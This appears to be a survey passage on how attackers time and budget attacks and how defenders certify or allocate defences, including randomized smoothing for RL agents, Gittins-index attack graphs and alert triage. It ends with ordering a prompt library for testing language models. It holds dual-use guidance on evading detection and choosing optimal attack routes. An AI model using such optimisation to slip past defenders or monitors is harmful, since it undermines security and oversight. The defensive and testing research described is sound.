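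*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that an attacker with several accounts can get around defences that keep a separate record for each. In the example, a new account starts with an empty memory, so the attacker can buy one whenever its price is less than the gains lost by waiting. A longer memory or a stricter threshold would make the attacker lose more by waiting, but it would also catch more innocent users, such as someone who submits a series of stills from a security camera.

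### Many small chances of detection

An attacker's risk of detection can also accumulate when every attempt is equally risky. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) models an attacker who has to break through $n$ defences in turn. Each attempt breaks the current defence with probability $p$, and a broken defence stays broken. Each failed attempt is detected with probability $d$, and detection ends the campaign and lets the defender repair everything.

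If each attempt has probability $p$ of beating a defence, an attacker fails $n(1-p)/p$ times on average before beating all $n$ defences. Lohn therefore estimates the chance of getting through undetected as $(1-d)^{n(1-p)/p}$, where $d$ is the probability that a failed attempt is detected. With 15 defences and $p=d=5\%$, the attacker fails 285 times on average and has about a 1 in 2.2 million chance of getting through undetected. Even among 100,000 independent attackers, the probability that at least one succeeds would be below 5%.

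This calculation understates the risk considerably, because it gives every attacker the average number of failures. The number varies by luck, and the attackers who get through are mostly those who broke each defence early. Under the same assumptions, an attacker passes a single defence undetected with probability

$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)(1-d)}=\frac{0.05}{0.0975}\approx 51\%,$$

and all 15 with probability $0.51^{15}$, or about 1 in 22,000. Among 100,000 attackers, at least one success is then almost certain, at 99%. Getting the risk below 5% takes 22 defences instead of 15.

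Lohn's main conclusion still holds after the correction. Each further defence roughly halves every attacker's chance, so one more defence makes up for twice as many attackers. As Lohn acknowledges, the model is also conservative in leaving out the possibility that a repair made after one attack would stop other attackers too. Valizadeh and van Dijk's model is built on that effect.

### When even the first attack is unwise

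Even when each attack raises the cost of the next, the first attack has only its base cost. If one attack does enough damage to cover that cost, and the attacker can stop afterwards, rising costs alone are no reason not to attack. In the example with the memory, an attacker with equal opportunities at every step should attack at least once if the damage is above 2 and never if it is below 2, which is the same as the one-attempt condition for fraud.

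The answer changes if a better opportunity is coming. An attack now adds $4\times2^{-g}$ to the cost of an attack $g$ steps later, so a first attack with damage $v$ is unwise when

$$v\;<\;2+4\times2^{-g}.$$

Suppose an attack would do 3 damage now and 9 at the next step. Attacking only at the next step nets 7, while attacking both times nets 1 + 5 = 6, so the attacker should wait. If the better opportunity is instead four steps away, attacking both times nets 7.75, so the first attack is worthwhile.

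Attacks that teach the defender something permanent call for more patience. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that a failed attempt costs an attacker little unless it reveals techniques or infrastructure in a way that makes later attacks harder. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, analyse an attacker with a single secret method of breaking into a system. The method survives to the next period with probability $S$ if the attacker uses it and $P$ if not, and a gain one period later counts $w$ times as much. Let $V$ be the value of having the method under the best policy. Using it when the stakes are $s$ brings $s+wSV$, and waiting brings $wPV$. The attacker should therefore wait whenever

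$$s\;<\;w\,(P-S)\,V .$$

If a die decides the stakes in each period, with $w=0.9$, $P=0.8$ and $S=0.4$, then $V$ is 5.77 and the threshold is 2.08, so the attacker passes up stakes of 1 and 2 even though attacking is free. If the possible stakes are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the threshold is 7.3 and the attacker also passes up 4. If the defender always learned to block the method after one use, so that $S=0$, the attacker would wait for 16 or more. The defender may close the gap while the attacker waits, so when $P$ is low, the best policy is to attack at once even for small stakes.

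The first attack is also unwise when the attacker needs many successes and can't expect to achieve them all. Lohn's attacker gains nothing until it has broken the last of 15 defences. It makes about 21 attempts per campaign on average, is nearly always detected, and succeeds once in 22,000 campaigns. Even without a penalty for detection, the first attempt is therefore worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than about 470,000 times the cost of one attempt. An attacker who has already passed 14 defences should continue for any prize worth more than 20 times that cost.

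## Guarantees, defences and tests built for the best schedule

A test attack may fail only because it was badly timed, so a defender would rather have a limit on the damage that holds for every schedule, including the optimal one that nobody has found. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove such a limit for agents whose observations an attacker can alter.

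The attacker has one budget $B$ for the whole game. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the change to the observation at step $t$, the changes must satisfy $\sqrt{\sum_t\|\varepsilon_t\|^2}\le B$. The attacker may use the whole budget at one step or spread it over several, and may decide how to use it as the game unfolds. Because the sizes are squared before they are added, four equal changes use as much budget as one change twice as large.

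The defender adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation, both in training and in use. Suppose that without an attack the noisy agent achieves some result, such as winning, with probability at least $p$. Under any attack within the budget, it still does so with probability at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For an agent that wins 99% of its games, the formula gives these guarantees against attacks of size $\sigma/2$ each:

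| Number of attacks | Budget used | Guaranteed chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99% |
| 1 | $0.5\sigma$ | 97% |
| 4 | $\sigma$ | 91% |
| 16 | $2\sigma$ | 63% |
| 36 | $3\sigma$ | 25% |

These attacks are small because their size is measured over all pixels together. On an 84-by-84 image, a change of size $\sigma/2$ spread evenly across the pixels alters each one by only $\sigma/168$.

### An attacker who learns from the noise

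Researchers already had this formula for classifiers that label one image. Noise turns the clean image into a round cloud of possible inputs, and the altered image into an identical cloud with a different centre. The clouds' overlap depends only on the distance between their centres, so a classifier that is right on nearly all of one cloud must be right on a good part of the other.

In a game, the attacker sees the agent's first move, which reveals something about the noise. The attacker might then alter the second observation only if the noise had already pushed the agent off course. This shifts only part of the cloud formed by the two noisy observations, so the result is no longer a round cloud around a new centre. The argument for one image fails here because it requires two clouds of the same shape.

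Kumar and colleagues repair it by working backwards from the end of the game:

1. A random attacker can do no better than the best of its own possible choices, so it is enough to consider attackers whose next change follows from what they have seen.
2. In the worst case, using up any leftover budget at the end never weakens the attacker.
3. Take the last two changes. Once the attacker has seen everything up to the earlier one, that change and the budget left for the later one are both settled. Together they move the cloud by exactly the budget that was left, however the attacker divides it. One change that uses all of it immediately is therefore just as bad in the worst case.
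4. Repeating this moves the whole budget to the first step, which leaves the problem of a single image and a distance of $B$.

In the worst case, then, timing gives the attacker no advantage, because a single observation decides the game. This differs from many of the earlier games, in which timing mattered. Kumar and colleagues construct a worst-case game with one step and a reward that depends on whether one observed number is below a threshold. An attack on it brings the agent down to exactly the guaranteed probability, so nobody can improve the formula without knowing more about the game than $p$.

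### What the certificate is worth in a game

To guarantee a minimum average score, the defender applies the formula to every possible score. Suppose a noisy agent scores 200 in 90% of its games and 100 in the rest, for an average of 190. Against an attacker with a budget of $B=\sigma$, it still scores 200 with probability at least 61%, so its average is at least 161.

The defender has to estimate these probabilities from a finite number of test games, which by itself limits the guarantee. Kumar and colleagues played 10,000 games for each certificate. Even if an agent won all of them, its win rate could only be proven to be at least 99.97% at 95% confidence, and its guaranteed chance of winning would fall below one half once $B$ exceeded about $3.4\sigma$. More noise raises this limit but also makes the agent play worse.

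Kumar and colleagues tested noisy agents on two Atari games, Pong and Freeway, and two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and MountainCar. In Pong and the pole task, the noisy agents' guaranteed score was higher than the score of undefended agents under an actual attack that used a threshold rule much like Lin's. A better-timed attack on the undefended agents would only widen the gap.

A similar attack on the noisy agents did far less damage than the certificate allows. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificate is too cautious or the attack was too weak.

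That version of Pong ended at the first goal, after about 100 steps. For a full game, which lasts until one side has 21 goals, the certificate guaranteed nothing useful. The formula accounts for the possibility that one change ruins every later reward, but in Pong play nearly starts over after each goal. To spoil all 21 rounds, an attacker needs about $\sqrt{21}\approx4.6$ times the budget for one round, but the agent can't tolerate 4.6 times as much noise.

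### Tighter bounds, and a limit on changed actions

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) calculates the lowest possible average reward directly, using convex optimisation to find the worst average among all probability distributions over games within a set distance of the normal one. Its certificates were higher than those of Kumar and colleagues at larger attack budgets, especially in Freeway, although the gap narrowed as the noise increased. For the pole task, the calculation took 0.016 seconds per budget instead of 0.039.

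Such gains have a limit. In a one-step game where the score falls steadily as one observed number rises, an attacker can reach the 2021 bound at every score at once. Therefore, no valid method that uses only the noisy agent's scores can guarantee more than that bound would with perfectly measured probabilities. Methods can improve only by reducing the loss from using a finite number of test games and score thresholds, and a defender should distrust any certificate above the limit.

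Mu and colleagues also certify agents against an attacker who can change a limited number of actions, which is closer to the budgets of Lin and Sun. The agent protects itself by sometimes taking an action other than its best one. Suppose it has two actions and takes the wrong one 20% of the time. If the attacker swaps the agent's preference at one step, the probability of the wrong action rises from 20% to 80%, so no course of the game becomes more than four times as likely. An agent that fails in 1% of games without an attack then fails in at most 4% after one swap, 16% after two and 64% after three.

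This simple version of the argument works only if the random choice comes after the attacker's swap and the agent succeeds 99% of the time despite making a deliberate mistake at every fifth step. Mu and colleagues use a more refined calculation. In the pole task, more randomness made the agent more robust against an attack based on Lin's rule.

### The price at which an attacker would walk away

A defender who knows how an attack proceeds can do more than add noise. *Security Games with Layered Defenses* (Ling, Černý and colleagues, 2026) studies a network with several routes to one target. Each route is a series of controls, such as a firewall followed by a password check, and the attacker must break all the controls on one route in order. Each attempt on a control takes time $\ell$ and succeeds with a probability $p$ that usually falls with each failure, until the control locks. The attacker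 can switch routes at any moment. Reaching the target at time $T$ is worth $e^{-\lambda T}$, where $\lambda$ is the rate at which the target loses value.

100 routes with 15 states each give $15^{100}$ combinations, too many to list. The Gittins index, which the statistician John Gittins developed for choosing among uncertain projects, avoids listing them by giving each route a number that depends only on that route's own state. The optimal attacker always continues with the route whose number is highest.

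Tan, Chin and Ling (2026), in *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*, explain the index as a buyout price, the smallest payment for which an attacker would abandon a route. Take a route with one control, and let $\beta=e^{-\lambda\ell}$ be the share of the prize's value that survives one attempt. An attacker who tries once and then takes the buyout $\gamma$ if it fails expects $\beta\,(p+(1-p)\gamma)$. Setting this equal to $\gamma$ gives the index:

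$$\gamma=\frac{\beta p}{1-\beta(1-p)}.$$

In an example from Ling and colleagues, an attack on one control succeeds with probability 0.8 on the first attempt and 0.6 on the second, and an attack on another control succeeds with probability 0.7. If each attempt costs a tenth of the prize's value, the indices are 0.88, 0.86 and 0.84 for probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The attacker tries the first control, then the other if that fails, then the first again if that fails too.

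As with fraud, an attacker should stay away if an alternative is worth more than the highest index in the network. Tan and colleagues add that the loss of value over time can represent the risk of detection, with $\beta$ as the chance that an attempt goes unnoticed.

### Defending against the wrong attacker

The defender in this model has a fixed total delay to divide among the controls, because long delays also annoy legitimate users. Ling and colleagues prove that a defender who plans for a greedy attacker can do arbitrarily badly. A greedy attacker picks the control with the highest chance of success on the next attempt, discounted for the time the attempt takes.

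For example, route A has ten controls that an attacker always gets past on the first attempt. Route B has one control that an attacker gets past half the time and that locks after one failed attempt. The defender has 60 minutes of delay to place, and a prize reached after 60 minutes is worth 0.7% of its original value ($\lambda=5$ per hour).

| Delay on A | Delay on B | Greedy attacker gets | Best attacker gets |
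|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | none | 0.7% | 50% |
| 34 minutes | 26 minutes | 6% | 6% |

Adding six minutes of delay to each control on route A lowers its score to 61%, still above route B's 50%. The greedy attacker therefore goes through all ten controls and arrives an hour later with almost nothing. No other placement of the delay works better against that attacker. But the best attacker tries route B immediately and succeeds half the time. A defender who plans for the best attacker puts nearly half the delay on route B.

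Ling and colleagues measured the error on randomly generated networks with three controls on each route and averaged over five networks per setting. The figures are the attacker's average reward, where 1 is the full prize.

| Routes | Rate at which the prize loses value, $\lambda$ | Planned for the best attacker | Planned for a greedy attacker: what the defender expects | Planned for a greedy attacker: what the best attacker gets |
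|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.060 | 0.077 | 0.16 |

In all 15 settings, planning the defence for the greedy attacker let the best attacker gain 1.2 to 2.6 times as much. It also made the defence look up to four times stronger than it was.

The search for a defence against the greedy attacker probably also explains part of this gap. It failed to find the best placement in the last row and in one other setting. In the last row, the defender who prepared for the greedy attacker expects to lose more to that attacker than the defender who prepared for the best attacker loses to the best one. A greedy attacker never does better than the best attacker, so the second defender's placement would have lost less to the greedy attacker too. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that the search against the greedy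 attacker has no guarantee, unlike the search against the best attacker.

Simple rules are sometimes optimal. If every route has a single control, all attempts take equally long and failed attempts never make a control easier to beat, the attacker does best by always trying the control it is most likely to beat. Ling and colleagues state this without requiring equal times, but by the index formula a quick attempt with a 50% chance of success can be worth more than a slow one with a 60% chance. If failed attempts never make a control harder to beat, as when each attempt wears it down, the attacker does best by choosing one route and staying on it.

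### Routes that split and rejoin

Routes through real networks are rarely separate, because breaking one control may open several ways forward. Tan and colleagues extend the index to networks whose routes split and rejoin, as long as the networks consist of nested stages and alternatives.

In one of their examples, the attacker can take a safe route that always succeeds after 2.5 units of time. Alternatively, it can spend 1 unit on a control that it always defeats, which exposes 20 others that each take 0.1 units and have a 10% chance of success. With $\lambda=1$, the safe route is worth $e^{-2.5}=0.082$. The route through the shared control is worth 0.177, because the attacker spends time on that control only once and can then try all 20 alternatives. An analyst who draws this network as 20 separate routes, each with its own copy of the shared control, would conclude that the safe route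 is best and underestimate the value of the best attack by more than half.

Tan and colleagues computed every index in under 15 seconds on all their test networks, while a standard solver that lists every situation did not finish within the 15-minute limit. Finding the best defence takes longer. For a network with 12 controls that allowed 10,000 failed attempts in total, their exact method took 11 minutes on eight processor cores, compared with 232 minutes for a method that estimates the effect of each delay from simulated attacks. The simulation method was faster on networks with many parallel routes, where attacks nearly always succeed and a few simulated runs are informative.

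The method stops working if the attacker must break all of several parallel branches, in any order. Tan and colleagues prove that finding the optimal attack is then NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to exist for every such network. Both papers assume that the defender knows how likely each attempt is to succeed. Ling and colleagues call estimating these probabilities one of the hardest tasks in modelling cybersecurity, though small errors in the estimates had little effect in their tests.

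### Which alerts to investigate

Many defences rely on people with limited time to check alerts. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) models a defender who can investigate only some of the alerts in each period, against an attacker with a budget for each period. An attack succeeds if the defender investigates none of the alerts it raises. The attacker knows the defender's rule for choosing alerts and every past investigation, but not which alerts the defender will choose this time.

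In their intrusion-detection test, normal traffic raised about 92,000 false alerts of seven types every half hour, and the defender could check between 500 and 1,500 of them. One attack raised six alerts, all of a type with about 1,600 false ones. If the defender spreads 1,000 checks evenly over the seven types, 143 go to this type, and the chance of catching the attack is about 43%. Putting 500 checks on this type raises the chance to 89%, but an attacker who knows the rule can choose an attack that raises other types of alert. The defender therefore has to choose at random how to divide its checks, similar to the random thresholds that Dritsoula and colleagues recommend.

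Tong and colleagues build the defender's rule in rounds. Each side starts with a plan that spreads its budget evenly. In each round, a solver finds the best random mixture of each side's plans, and reinforcement learning trains a new plan for each side that does well against the other's mixture. The new plans join the list, and the process ends when neither side can improve, which took fewer than 15 rounds. During training, the attacker's budget is limited only on average, which errs on the side of a stronger attacker. A learned plan may still fall short of the best one, so the rule has been tested against strong attackers but has no guarantee.

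In the intrusion test, the trained rule did about 50% better than spreading the checks evenly. Following the detection software's built-in priorities did worse than an even spread, because an attacker can choose attacks that trigger low-priority alerts. In a test on credit-card fraud, the trained rule usually did at least 25% better than the alternatives, which included two earlier game-theoretic methods.

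Misjudging the attacker's budget raised losses only slightly, by about 5% in the intrusion test and by less than 10% in the fraud test. Overestimating the budget was slightly better in the intrusion test and underestimating it in the fraud test, so the study does not establish which error is generally safer.

Preparing for the strongest attacker can make a defence worse against a weaker one. In the fraud test, Tong and colleagues also tried a greedy attacker who spends its budget on attacks in order of expected gain. Against this attacker, RIO, an earlier method, did 8% better than the trained rule when the defender had few checks and 13% better when it had many. But with many checks, an attacker who planned properly could raise RIO's losses by nearly 18%.

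### Dividing a test budget

Testers must also schedule a budget of attempts. Different attack algorithms succeed on different images, so a tester of image classifiers has to decide how much computing to give each algorithm. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measure computing in queries, each of which is one forward or backward pass through the classifier. They measure each algorithm's success by the smallest change to an image that it needs to make the classifier fail.

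The greedy rule of Scionis and colleagues starts with no queries for any algorithm. At each step it considers raising one algorithm's share to a higher level, between 100 and 1,000 queries per run, and takes the option with the highest expected improvement per added query. The target is the result of running every algorithm in the pool at full length. The rule isn't guaranteed to find the best division of queries, which the researchers say they can't compute.

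They built the divisions using 17 classifiers and tested them on 13 others. The table shows for how many of the 13 the result was at least as strong as AutoAttack's. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks. The full range covers all sizes of change, and the standard size is the one AutoAttack's users normally report.

| How the size of a change is measured | Full range, 4,000 queries | Full range, 12,000 queries | Standard size, 4,000 queries | Standard size, 12,000 queries |
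|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over all pixels | 8 | 13 | 2 | 10 |
| Root of the summed squares | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Largest change to any pixel | 9 | 10 | 4 | 5 |

The comparison at 12,000 queries gives the new method an advantage, because AutoAttack never used more than about 7,000 on these 13 classifiers. At 4,000 queries, the new method is clearly better when the size of the change to the image is measured by the root of the summed squares (the L2 norm). When size is measured by the largest change to any pixel (the L∞ norm), which most defences train against, AutoAttack remains slightly stronger at the standard size.

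Finding the division also takes queries that the budget doesn't count. Scionis and colleagues first ran the whole pool on the 17 classifiers, and a single algorithm with all its restarts and variants can take 15,000 queries per image. Using the 4,000-query division instead of running the whole pool on every new classifier saves queries overall only after about 18 to 24 further classifiers. AutoAttack needs no preparation, but the division is a stronger test and lets the tester set the number of queries in advance.

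A fixed division also lets the tester stop early. Further queries can only reduce the size of the smallest change found to fool a classifier, so its measured robustness never rises as testing continues. If a new classifier does worse after 4,000 queries than the current one does after 12,000, the tester can reject it and skip the other 8,000.

The same trade-off applies to a fixed library of tests, such as a set of prompts for checking a language model. If the tests succeed independently and the tester wants to find one failure as quickly as possible, the Gittins index gives the best order. When delay hardly reduces the value of a success, the index ranks each test by its chance of success divided by its cost. For example, if ten of 100 equally costly tests have a 20% chance of exposing a failure and the other 90 have a 1% chance, the tester makes about 11 attempts on average in the best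 order and about 32 in random order. Sorting the library is worthwhile if it costs less than the 21 attempts saved on each system, multiplied by the number of systems checked. The saving shrinks if similar tests tend to give the same result. A test that finds nothing then lowers the chances of others like it, so the tester should update the order after each result.
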